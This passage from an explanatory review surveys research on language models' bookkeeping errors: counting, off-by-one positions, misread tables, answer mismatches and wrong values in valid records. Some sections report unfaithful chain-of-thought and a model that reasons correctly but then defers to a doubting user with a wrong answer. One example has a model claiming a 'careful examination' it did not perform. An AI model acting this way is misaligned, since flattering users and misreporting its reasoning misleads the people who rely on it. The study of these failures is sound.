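Both causes reduced accuracy. Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models mostly avoided this drop, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added errors to the history. Size didn't help with this, and even the largest models did worse as the share of wrong answers rose.

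Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue text in the same way it has gone so far. If the conversation contains many wrong totals, another wrong total is a natural continuation. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning kept earlier errors from affecting the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that weren't reasoning.

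The formula's assumption that all steps are equally hard can also be wrong. *LEAD* (2026) tested models on long puzzles, with the method supplied in the prompt, and found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. A model's average accuracy per step can then be misleading, because how long it runs without an error depends on how soon it reaches a hard step.

### More to keep track of, and newer models

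Some tasks require a model to keep track of several values at once. Malek and colleagues had models count how often each word on a short list occurred in a paragraph. In the longer of two sets of paragraphs, GPT-4o solved all the problems with one word to count, 50% of those with three and 30% of those with six. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 solved at least 95% in each case, but fewer than 40% when it had to count three or more words in texts more than ten times as long. The scoring was lenient, since a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right.

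Malek and colleagues also made arithmetic stories harder to follow by adding events such as two people swapping all their apples. A swap like this changes two amounts at once, and a model that updates only one will get later steps wrong. They attribute many of the failures in their tests to small errors that accumulate over the steps.

Newer models can keep track of a single value over many more steps. Dai and Fan gave three models from 2026 a starting number and a list of amounts to add or subtract. Claude Sonnet 5 still got the totals right at 320 changes, where the test stopped, even though it loses count of identical items at 89. GPT-5.6 Terra also reached 320, with about 95% accuracy. Gemini 3.7 Flash can count 352 identical items but began to fail at 276 changes.

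In another of their tests, models tracked four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning lengthened the series that 12 of 13 models could follow, by a median factor of 4.6. Across the same tests, it raised counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. A model can write down each object's location after a given swap and find it again.

Pai and Xian (2026) ran a much more demanding test in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. The procedure has 64 rounds and takes 196 calls to simple tools. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to carry four large numbers from call to call and reorder them after each round, and one wrong digit makes the final result wrong.

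Of the 34 runs on one provider's servers that produced a fingerprint, 21 got it right. Another 71 runs never produced one, though some were trial runs that the researchers had abandoned. The success rate was therefore between 20% and 62%, which by the horizon formula means an accuracy of 99.2% to 99.8% per call. The most common new mistake was putting the four numbers in the wrong order. In seven runs, the model skipped from round 39 to round 48.

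gpt-oss-120b could do this only if its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, in its separate reasoning channel. When the researchers removed the reasoning, success collapsed. When they moved the same text into the model's visible replies, it still failed, usually within the first 12 to 24 calls. This seems at odds with the dictionary test, where the Qwen3 models did well without seeing their earlier reasoning. One difference may be that a model can rebuild the total from the dictionary words alone, whereas in MD5 it also has to remember where it is in the procedure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the moved text contained the same information.

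### When a program does the counting

Many models can avoid these errors by writing and running a short program, which counts and adds perfectly when given the right data. Most of the tests above didn't let them do this.

But access to a tool doesn't guarantee a correct count. Ríos-García and colleagues told models to count lists with Python and to submit the original list with the count. Accuracy rose, but the models still made mistakes, and the gap between easy and hard kinds of item grew.

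One possible reason is that a model may have to copy the list into the program. Dai and Fan asked two models only to copy a row of identical items into a tool, not to count them. One copied exactly up to 420 items and the other up to 448. Beyond that, the first left out 50 to 200 items at a time and the second added as many as 475. A program that receives a faulty copy will count the copy correctly and return the wrong total. Dai and Fan point out that a tool avoids this problem if it reads the stored data directly.

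Sato notes that a model may skip the tool and do the sum itself when the numbers are small, and that it can also make a mistake when putting the tool's result into its answer. In the MD5 test, the tools never made an error, and the failures came from what the model passed to them.

A program can't do every count alone. It can count the rows in a payment file, but before it can count the complaints in a customer's letter, a person or a model has to decide which sentences are complaints. A model can list the complaints for the program to count, but the total will be right only if the model has listed every complaint exactly once.

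## Pointing to the neighbouring item, line or row

A model can count a list correctly and still pick the wrong item from it. Counting only has to produce the list's length, but picking the fifth item requires matching positions to items. A model may have to find the item at a given position ("Which name is fifth?") or the position of a given item ("Where is Dunn on the list?"). In either task, an error of one place gives the item or position next to the correct one.

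### How a position comes out wrong by one

Some off-by-one errors depend on where the count starts. In everyday English the first item on a list is number 1, but in Python and many other programming languages it is number 0, so item 3 in those languages is the fourth on the list. In a spreadsheet, the column headings usually take up row 1, so the first record is in row 2.

Other errors depend on whether a range includes its end. Lines 40 to 52 of a file are 13 lines if line 52 counts and 12 if it doesn't. People make these errors too. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes an edit that replaces "lines 40–52" as overwriting "the wrong twelve lines", though most readers would take the range to mean 13.

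Counting backwards requires a subtraction. In a list of L items, the nth from the end has the position

L − n + 1

from the start. The third from the end of 20 items is therefore number 18, and someone who forgets the "+ 1" picks number 17.

### Short lists, forwards and backwards

In *The Position Curse*, Zhang and colleagues tested models on lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. The models had to find the item at a given position or the position of a given item. They had to count forwards or backwards from one end of the list or from another item, as in "What item is one position before X?" Each prompt started with three solved examples, which showed whether to count from 0 or 1.

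Counting forwards from the start was easiest, and the larger Gemma and GPT models came close to a perfect score. Counting backwards from the end was harder in every model family, and on 20-letter lists the smallest Qwen3.5 model did about as well as random guessing. Counting from another letter was also hard. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 9 billion parameters, was right 15.2% of the time when asked how far one letter was from another.

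Many of the errors on backward questions were off by much more than one place. On ten-letter lists, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers to forward questions were mostly at or near the right position, but on backward questions it kept giving the same few answers regardless of the position asked about.

The paper also shows short examples using letter lists, bullet lists and code blocks. One is the two-branch code that Claude Opus 4.6 usually got wrong. The abstract calls it a two-line snippet, but it has four lines, so some of the failures may come from doubt about what counts as a branch. The four-letter list that Claude sometimes got wrong doesn't have this ambiguity.

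Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model numbers the items in order as it reads. Each item's number would then give its position from the start, and the last item's number would give the length of the list. No item would be labelled with its position from the end, so the model would have to find two numbers and subtract one from the other. This would explain why the same models could count these lists almost perfectly, but it is speculation, since the researchers didn't look for the numbers inside the models they tested.

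### What size, reasoning and training did

In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models were much better at counting from the start of a list, but only slightly better at counting from the end. Reasoning helped only the larger models, mostly on backward questions. Each model could use at most 256 tokens for reasoning, which may have been too few for a weaker model to write out a numbered 20-item list and check it.

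Further training also helped. Zhang and colleagues built about 70,000 training examples, most of which involved counting backward or counting from another item. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on these with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Then they tested it on a different task, working out what short Python expressions return from a list.

| Kind of expression | Before training | After training |
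|---|---|---|
| Count from the start | 93% | 99% |
| Count from the end | 17% | 71% |
| Calculate the position first | 22% | 68% |
| Reorder or cut the list first | 23% | 72% |
| Look up the position in the same list | 6% | 44% |
| Average | 32.2% | 70.8% |

The much larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose only from 43.8% to 52.6% with the same method, still well below the trained 4-billion-parameter model. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from too little training on the task rather than from small model size. Retraining all the weights of the small model raised its average only to 36.2%, but that run used a fifth as much training data, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two methods.

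### The right sentence and the wrong timestamp

In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) studied off-by-one errors in a practical task, finding clips for a podcast about the US Congress. The model receives a transcript of 2,772 sentences, each with start and end times in milliseconds, and a quotation of one to ten sentences. It has to return the quotation's start and end times. An answer is off by one if it starts or ends exactly one sentence too early or too late, which would cut a sentence from the clip or add an unrelated one.

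The prompt's layout made a large difference. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, with 180 attempts per layout. JSON here means the transcription service's own format, which puts both times before the text.

| Order within each entry | Quotation placed | Exact | Off by one | Off by more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then both times | Before transcript | 91.1% | 5.0% | 3.9% |
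| Text, then both times | After transcript | 82.2% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| Start time, text, end time | Before transcript | 83.3% | 12.8% | 3.9% |
| Start time, text, end time | After transcript | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.9% |
| Both times, then text | Before transcript | 72.2% | 20.6% | 7.2% |
| Both times, then text | After transcript | 38.9% | 36.7% | 24.4% |
| JSON | Before transcript | 83.3% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
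| JSON | After transcript | 52.2% | 28.3% | 19.4% |

Off-by-one answers fell from 66 with the worst layout to 9 with the best, which accounts for about 60% of the gain in exact answers. A likely reason is that when the times come first, the numbers right after a sentence belong to the next sentence, so a model that finds the right text and copies the numbers after it will be off by one. JSON did better than plain text in the same order, perhaps because its brackets show where each entry ends. Putting the quotation first also helps because the model can then look for it while reading the transcript.

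Reasoning recovered much of the accuracy lost to a bad layout. It raised the share of exact answers from 37% to between 71% and 77% in the worst layout, and from 89% to between 94% and 96% in the best. The model used roughly 600 to 850 tokens, even when the limit was 20,000.

Larger models did better, and the kind of error changed with size. When the quotation came after a JSON transcript, the smallest models often missed the passage altogether, mid-sized ones more often missed by one sentence, and the largest usually found the exact boundaries. GPT-5 was exact 96.7% of the time in the best layout, and nearly all its remaining errors were off by one sentence, since its score reached essentially 100% once McCammon accepted off-by-one answers. Some of these errors depended on the layout. For example, GPT-5 got one sentence wrong in all three attempts with the best layout but right in all three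 with JSON.

Ordinary search software can find a word-for-word quotation without a language model. When the wording differed slightly, McCammon used this software to pick out a short stretch of the transcript and gave the model only that stretch. Accuracy rose by 4 to 50 percentage points, and weaker models gained the most.

### Older errors in sums and programs

The same kind of slip appeared within numbers. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 add numbers of seven to nine digits. The model's tokenizer split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas made it split the number as people do, into 8, 302 and 080, and raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%.

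In a larger set of 1,300 sums with commas, the model made 25 mistakes, 24 of them off by one. Without commas, on sums whose answer was as long as one of the numbers added, 53 of 56 mistakes were off by one. Nearly all of these errors were in the last digit of a token.

A missed carry could produce this pattern. In 1,250,700 + 1,340,600, the last groups add up to 1,300, which carries 1 into the middle group and makes it 591. The model writes from left to right, so it has to write the middle group before the last one. If it misses the carry, it writes 590. But Singh and Strouse found no link between accuracy and the total number of carries in a sum, so this explanation is uncertain.

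Programs that models write can also contain position errors. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, sorted the mistakes that GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder made on 2,268 programming problems. Using the wrong convention, such as counting from 0 where the problem counted from 1, made up 2.5% of the mistakes, and miscalculating a position made up another 2.2%. These figures cover only mistakes that the problems' tests caught. A program that goes wrong only on the last item of a list can pass if no test checks that item.

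### Line numbers in code editing

Coding tools often ask a model for only the changed part of a file, so the model has to indicate where the change goes, either by giving line numbers or by quoting some of the existing code. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained an older 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to use each method and measured how often the edited program worked.

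| How the model writes the edit | Programs that worked |
|---|---|
| Line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same, with numbers printed beside the original code | 31.1% |
| Line numbers, with three unchanged lines around each change | 33.2% |
| The same, with numbers printed beside the original code | 37.7% |
| Quoted code, just enough to identify the place | 45.7% |
| Quoted code, at least three unchanged lines | 54.4% |
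| The whole program again | 57.1% |

Printing the line numbers helped, but quoting the code still worked better. One reason may be that the standard format also requires the length of each changed block and its line number in the new version of the file, neither of which the model can copy from the printed numbers. *SWE-Tester* (2026) also has its models quote code, on the grounds that language models "often struggle with precise line numbers".

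A line number that is off by one can corrupt a file without warning. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files, with the correct result of each edit known in advance, after shifting the files by one line. Edits that relied on line numbers were applied in the wrong place and corrupted the file 99.1% of the time, with no error message. Edits that quoted the existing code exactly never did this. If the software couldn't find the quoted code, it rejected the edit, and a model could try again.

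Quoting is less safe when the software accepts approximate matches. In one test, such software misplaced 2.3% of single edits and 39.3% of edits that changed several parts of a file. No language model wrote these edits, so the figures measure the effect of a slip, not how often models make one. A line number can also become wrong through no mistake of the model's, if another edit adds a line above it after the model has read the file.

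### Rows and columns in tables

In a table, a shift of one row can make every entry wrong. Suppose a model writes a Python program to match five patients with their daily doses of a blood thinner. The program numbers the patients from 0 but subtracts 1 from each number to find the dose, as if the count had started at 1. Baker, patient 1, gets dose 0, which belongs to Adams. Adams, patient 0, gets dose −1, which in Python means the last item on the list, so the program runs without an error.

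| Patient | Correct dose | Dose after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 3 mg | 4 mg |
| Baker | 5 mg | 3 mg |
| Cruz | 2 mg | 5 mg |
| Dunn | 6 mg | 2 mg |
| Evans | 4 mg | 6 mg |

Every dose is now wrong, and Dunn gets a third of the right amount, but each value looks normal. The doses still add up to 20 mg, and their average, maximum and minimum are unchanged, so none of those figures would reveal the shift. A model can also cause a similar shift partway down the table when copying it. If it skips the dose for Cruz, Cruz and Dunn each get the dose from the row below, and Evans gets either nothing or an invented value.

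A table may also be misaligned before it reaches the model. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) tests models on tables in which one column, such as systolic blood pressure, has shifted down. A model that reads straight across such a table will give patients other people's readings, even if it follows each row correctly.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, measured how often models misread intact tables. They counted answers in which the model cited a wrong value, confused rows or columns, made up an entry or left out a needed row. In one case, a model mistook a value in the "Organization" column for one in the "Award" column. On a standard set of table questions, such errors appeared in 35.5%, 16.2% and 14.0% of answers from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively,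 and in 5.7% of answers from gpt-oss-20b. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the answers and was right about 93% of the time in a manual check, so the lowest rate is particularly uncertain.

All four models reasoned before answering, so reasoning didn't eliminate the errors. After misreading a value, a model often repeated the mistake because it relied on its own text instead of rereading the table. Telling the 8-billion-parameter model not to omit or miscite anything lowered its error rate only to 12.5%.

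Training on table questions didn't help with this either. It raised one model's share of correct final answers from 43% to 76%, but the share of its answers with a misreading also rose, from 17.6% to 19.3%. That may be partly because the trained model wrote more and so had more chances to make mistakes. Final answers are also a poor guide to how accurately a model read the table, since 47% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that contained a misreading still reached the right result.

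Those models are small, and the strongest models probably misread tables less often. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models convert images of document pages into text. On tables, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 out of 100 and Gemini 4 Argon 92.8. One serious error, such as swapping two column headings, costs a page at least ten points, so these averages allow for serious errors on many pages. They don't separate shifted rows or columns from misread characters. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose product came first with 94.6.

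## Correct working followed by a different answer

An answer mismatch occurs when a model calculates the right result but reports a different one. Suppose an invoice lists three chairs at £40 each and £15 for delivery. The model writes that the chairs cost £120 and the total is £135, but ends its reply with "Total due: £125".

A right answer with wrong reasons is a different error from an answer mismatch. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the exam that Spanish doctors take to enter specialist training. One question asks for the most plausible cause of clubbed fingertips in an ex-smoker with chronic lung disease. MedGemma-27B correctly chose lung cancer, but it rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a classic cause of clubbing, on the grounds that the two don't usually occur together.

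This error also differs from unfaithful reasoning, in which the working doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It almost always answered no, citing India's position in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no 63% of the time, giving the reason that "south of" means little for places so far apart. Each argument fits its own answer, but no consistent rule could produce both, so the model probably had an unstated bias toward "no". By a strict test, this kind of contradiction affected 13.5% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

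A reader can spot an answer mismatch in a single reply, but detecting unfaithful reasoning requires several replies or access to the model's internals. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of nine open models and found that the models often kept writing steps after an internal signal for the answer had settled. Those steps may be correct and agree with the answer, so unfaithful reasoning isn't in itself a bookkeeping error.

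### Logic with invented names

The most detailed study of answer mismatch is the Novel Operator Test, in which Rao and colleagues had five models evaluate chains of true-or-false operations. Four of the nine operations have familiar names, such as AND and OR, and four have invented ones, such as TARN. The ninth, ZENT, is XOR under a new name. Each prompt includes a table of the operation's result for every pair of inputs, so the model doesn't need to know the operation already. The chains have one to ten steps, with 50 problems for each operation at each length.

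ZENT gives "True" if its two inputs differ and "False" if they are the same. Take a seven-step chain with the inputs True, False, False, True, True, False, True and True:

| Step | Value so far | Next input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | False | True |
| 2 | True | False | True |
| 3 | True | True | False |
| 4 | False | True | True |
| 5 | True | False | True |
| 6 | True | True | False |
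| 7 | False | True | True |

In all 31 of its errors on seven-step chains, Claude Sonnet 4 worked through the steps correctly and reached the correct answer, "True", but then answered "False".

This table shows how many of the 450 problems at each length the models got wrong:

| Model | 2 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 109 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 10 | 31 | 3 |
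| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 | 30 | 36 | 59 |
| QwQ-32B | 23 | 12 | 35 | 49 |
| o3-mini | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of these errors have other causes. GPT-4o did badly on two-step chains because it usually answered without writing out any working. Llama also skipped the working on some long chains. On nine-step chains of one invented operation, its wrong replies averaged two tokens, while its correct replies averaged 340. Of the two reasoning models, QwQ-32B got about a tenth of the ten-step chains wrong, while o3-mini made two mistakes in all 4,500 problems. Rao and colleagues don't report whether QwQ's wrong answers followed correct working.

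Claude's errors on seven-step chains were different because they followed about 348 tokens of correct working. The text clearly contained the right value. When Rao and colleagues showed the faulty chains to GPT-4o in new conversations, GPT-4o read it off correctly in 30 of 31, and Claude did so in all 31.

Rao and colleagues suggest that seven-step chains are just too long for Claude to summarise reliably, and that it works more cautiously on longer ones. This is a guess, and seven steps may not be special. Claude made almost as many errors, 30, on three-step chains, but the researchers report checking the working only for seven-step chains and for a set that mixed several operations. The mixed chains had three, five or seven steps, and 17 of Claude's 19 errors on them were mismatches. Length alone can't be the cause, since Claude made only three errors on ten-step chains.

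The invented name ZENT seems to have affected Claude's answers even though its working was correct. XOR and ZENT follow the same rule, but on seven-step chains Claude got all 50 XOR problems right and 10 of the 50 ZENT problems wrong. In a second run, it made no errors on XOR and nine on ZENT.

Rao and colleagues also repeated the seven-step test at three levels of randomness, with 900 attempts at each. Mismatches occurred in 51 to 57 attempts per level, or about 6%. At the lowest level, 46% of the 31 original mismatches recurred and the rest did not. Because 46% is far above the overall rate of 6%, some problems are evidently much more likely than others to cause a mismatch.

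### Did the answer come before the working?

The standard prompt told models to "Answer with only True or False". Claude wrote out its working anyway, but it may sometimes have followed the instruction first by writing "False", and only then solved the problem. If so, it guessed too early and failed to correct the guess, rather than losing a result it had already found.

Rao and colleagues write that Claude computes "True" and "then declares" "False", which suggests that the answer came last. But they don't explain how they extracted the answer from each reply, so Claude may have guessed before working through the problem. That would also fit the reported errors. If Claude had opened one in seven of its 450 replies with "False" regardless of the problem, about half of those answers would have been wrong, giving roughly 32 errors, all of them "False" where the correct answer was "True".

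The researchers prompted Claude to look up each step in the table and fill in the result, with a space for the final answer at the end. On six of the operations, its errors on seven-step chains fell from 34 in 300 to none. But the prompt both made the working more explicit and put the answer last, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the errors.

Another prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a clearly marked final answer. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on two-step TARN chains from 33% to 100%, but the researchers didn't try it on Claude. That would have better tested whether Claude had been answering too early.

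In either case, software that reads only the final "True" or "False" would record the wrong value, even though the same reply contains the right one.

This is also the clearest effect in only one of five models, all from 2024 or 2025. Newer models still make such mistakes, but there is little evidence of how often. Humanity's First Exam found 42 answer mismatches, or about one for every 230 combinations of model and prompt, counting one wrong reply per combination.

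### Choosing the wrong option after a correct calculation

Models can also go wrong when matching their result to one of the options in a multiple-choice question. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models 300 school-level maths problems in several formats. In the main multiple-choice format, each problem had five options, the last being "Something else". Trained graders accepted the models' working only if every step was right, while software checked the chosen option.

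If a model's working is right on 81% of problems but it chooses the right option on only 67%, then it failed to choose the right option after correct working on at least 14% of problems. The last column shows this minimum for each model.

| Model | Working right | Option right | Working right, option not right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.0% | 11.7% | at least 35.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.9% | 54.3% | at least 0.5% |
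| Llama 3 8B | 81.0% | 66.7% | at least 14.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 69.7% | at least 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 89.5% | at least 4.2% |

Some of these cases are not answer mismatches. GPT-4o sometimes solved the problem but didn't name an option. In other cases, a model made a mistake with a decimal point or a unit when comparing its result with the options. The 8-billion-parameter Llama chose a wrong option after a valid calculation in about 9% of its faulty replies. Here the model picks the wrong option itself, so this isn't a failure of symbol binding.

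Models had more trouble when the correct option was "Something else". With that as the answer to every problem, GPT-3.5 still worked out 80.0% of the problems correctly but chose the right option only 16.7% of the time. Models often picked the number closest to their own result, or kept recalculating until they got one of the listed numbers. Changing the wording to "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's score to 32.3%. GPT-4o, however, chose correctly 97.7% of the time, so the problem had largely disappeared in the strongest model by late 2024.

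The study also shows that models can be less accurate when they answer too early. Models tended to answer true-or-false questions before solving them. GPT-3.5 was right 49% of the time when Song and colleagues proposed the correct result and asked it to confirm with a yes or no, and 80% of the time when they told it to solve the problem first.

### Forgetting the results of a long search

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) calls a final answer an "unfaithful conclusion" if it contradicts, ignores or only partly reflects the steps before it. In the paper's simplest example, a model correctly derives x = 5 but concludes that x = 7.

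The observed example is less clear-cut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was playing the 24 game, where a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. It tried many combinations, but when the prompt required a list of all its attempts, it listed only a few. The list was incomplete but did not contradict the working, though the omission would matter just as much to someone who needed the full list.

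Lu and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for ending with a result rather than for summarising everything that came before, and that recent text influences the summary too much. They didn't test either explanation or measure how often the error happens.

### Giving in to a user after reasoning correctly

Models more often give an answer that contradicts their working after a user questions a correct answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times, for example by expressing doubt, citing supposed experts or suggesting a wrong answer. In one conversation, the question was where tonsil tissue is commonly found in the throat and mouth, and the right option was C. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B again concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, but told the user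 it was D.

On general-knowledge questions, Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one 12.0% of the time with reasoning on and 30.1% with it off. Its working still supported the right answer in 50.7% of first switches with reasoning and 12.8% without. Multiplying these figures gives an overall rate of about 6% with reasoning and 4% without, so mismatches between working and answer were slightly more common with reasoning, even though the model gave in much less often.

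Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, had a similar share of correct working at the first switch, 52.9% on a harder set of questions. The share was 19% to 22% for Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its steps in the visible reply instead of in a separate reasoning channel. A separate channel may make a model more likely to give an answer that differs from its working, but the figures for these two models are based on few cases.

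The researchers also checked which letter Qwen was most likely to write immediately after its reasoning. It was the right letter in 84% of the mismatches, and the right letter's average probability across all the mismatches was 82%. A model would seldom fail to write a letter that probable, so the measurement probably shows what Qwen would have answered before writing the rest of its reply to the user.

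The researchers tried to fix such mismatches by making the final answer agree with the working, but on two sets of multiple-choice questions this spoiled more answers than it corrected. They attribute the failure to the user's wrong suggestion, which also appears in the working and can mislead the model when it writes the answer again.

In these mismatches, the model may be deferring to the user rather than losing track of its result, in which case they are not bookkeeping errors. Either way, the record can end up wrong. If a clerk asks "Are you sure?" about a correct entry, the model may replace it with a wrong one even though its check has just confirmed the original.

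### Right answers with wrong reasons

Checking only a model's working misses cases where its final answer doesn't match. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues used the Spanish exam to measure the reverse problem, faulty reasoning that a check of the answers alone misses because the answer is correct. They asked four open models to say whether each option was the one to mark and to give a one-sentence reason. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then compared the reasons with doctors' published explanations.

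The table covers 108 questions. It shows how often a model chose the right option but rejected at least one wrong option for a bad reason.

| Model | Right answers graded | Share with a bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% |

The smallest model did clearly worse than the two largest, but the differences among the other three could be chance. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which made no detectable difference. The models were about as confident when a reason was bad as when all the reasons were sound, so a hospital couldn't use their confidence to find the bad reasons.

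The true rates may be lower because the judge sometimes misread negatively worded options. One option stated that a high level of protein in a patient's urine was unlikely. Gemma rejected it because a high level was likely, the same reason the doctor gave, but the judge marked this wrong. The judge made the same mistake with two other models. The researchers warn that such errors inflate the rate for every model, and no doctor has checked the judge's grades. Gemma had only 67 right answers, so each misjudged answer can raise its rate by 1.5 percentage points.

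The models had their reasoning mode turned off. Gemma got 77% of the questions right when it gave only an option number and 62% when it also had to explain every option. The other three models lost four or five percentage points. Asking for an explanation can therefore lower accuracy, at least when the model must explain and choose in the same reply.

A model can also get the right answer because of a bias unrelated to the problem. In Song and colleagues' maths test, Gemma 7B evidently answered "True" to almost every true-or-false question, since it was right on 98% of them when the answer was "True" but only 10% when it was "False".

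Gaps in reasoning can be harder to spot in the answers of stronger models. Arcuschin and colleagues studied correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, correctly answered that only n = 1 works. But for n = 2 it tried only one set of values, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every larger n. It also made a bookkeeping error in its example for n = 1, writing b = 3 and c = 2 but calculating with b = 2 and c = 3.

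In a new conversation, Claude identified the generalisation to every larger n as invalid. Reasoning versions of models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba all took fewer such shortcuts than non-reasoning versions, and the share of their correct answers that contained one was about 17 percentage points lower.

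## Valid records with wrong values

Many businesses use language models to turn invoices, clinic letters and tax documents into records with fixed fields. Other software then stores each record or acts on it, so developers give the model a schema that defines the record's fields, the type of value each one takes and how they nest.

The simplest way to get a model to follow a schema is to put it in the prompt. Models usually comply, but not always. Constrained decoding enforces the schema by blocking every token that would break the format before the software picks the next one. If a field called "side" accepts only "left" or "right", the model can't write "both" or add a comment. Many systems also check the finished record against the schema and, if it fails, send the error message back to the model for another try. These checks can include rules that connect several fields, such as requiring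 the lines of an invoice to add up to its total.

Suppose a doctor's note reads "Ms Reyes, 3 March 2026. Fracture of the left wrist. Ibuprofen 400 mg three times a day", and a model turns it into this record:

```
{
  "patient": "Reyes",
  "visit_date": "2026-03-03",
  "fracture_site": "wrist",
  "side": "right",
  "dose_mg": 400,
  "doses_per_day": 3
}
```

The record has all its fields, the date is in the right format, both numbers are positive whole numbers, and "right" is one of the two sides the schema allows. Constrained decoding and validation would both accept it, because the record would be just as valid if Ms Reyes had broken her right wrist. Any of the slips in the earlier sections, such as a shifted row or an overlooked "not", can cause this kind of value error.

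### How often the values are right

*The Structured Output Benchmark*, from April 2026, tested 21 models on 5,000 records drawn from encyclopedia passages, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from meeting transcripts. The models received everything as text, including the scans and the meetings, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech. The main measure is

value accuracy = values that exactly match the reference record / values in the reference record.

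The Reyes record has five of its six values right, so it would score 83%. A record that breaks the schema scores zero, no matter how many of its values are right.

The table shows results on the encyclopedia passages for eight of the models.

| Model | Valid form | Values right | Whole record right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 97.4% | 82.8% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.6% |
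| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4% | 80.9% | 45.9% |
| Phi-4 | 97.4% | 79.8% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 79.5% | 41.2% |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0% | 75.4% | 38.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 69.3% | 37.6% |

Value accuracy was lower on the other sources. The best model on scanned documents, Gemma 4 31B, got 67.2% of the values right, and the best on transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 23.7%. In one meeting, the speakers discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the target age as "25 to 35".

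These scores also count many harmless differences as errors. One question is whether the film directors Hal Ashby and Ciro Ippolito have the same nationality. The record has six values: two names, two nationalities, a yes-or-no answer and a written explanation. A model that writes "United States" instead of "American" loses a point, and no model is likely to match the reference explanation word for word. If only the explanation differs, the record scores 83%, the same as the record with the wrong wrist. A list with the right items in a different order also loses points.

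The researchers also report a score that gives partial credit for shared words. It raises GLM-4.7 from 83.0% to 88.4% on the passages and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 23.7% to 46.4% on the transcripts. But it would give "25 to 35" more than half credit, because two of its three words match the reference. Neither score therefore measures how often the models make errors that would matter to a user.

The researchers also held the models back by switching reasoning off, or setting it to the minimum where they couldn't, because they think companies usually run this kind of work that way. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. The researchers' company entered its own model, Interfaze-Beta, which came fifth on the passages. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but the gap between form and content appears in every company's models.

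### What size and constrained decoding change

*The Structured Output Benchmark* concludes that size doesn't predict the quality of structured output. In one of its examples, Schematron-8B beat the larger GPT-OSS-20B. But GPT-OSS-20B lost many of its points for invalid records. Dividing its value accuracy by its share of valid records gives an accuracy of about 81% on those records, compared with 76% for Schematron.

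Within a model family, larger models did modestly better. Qwen3 got 77.8% of the values right with 30 billion parameters and 81.1% with 235 billion, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 Mini by 1.6 points. Newer generations gained little. GPT-4.1 scored 81.1%, GPT-5 79.5% and GPT-5.4 82.5%.

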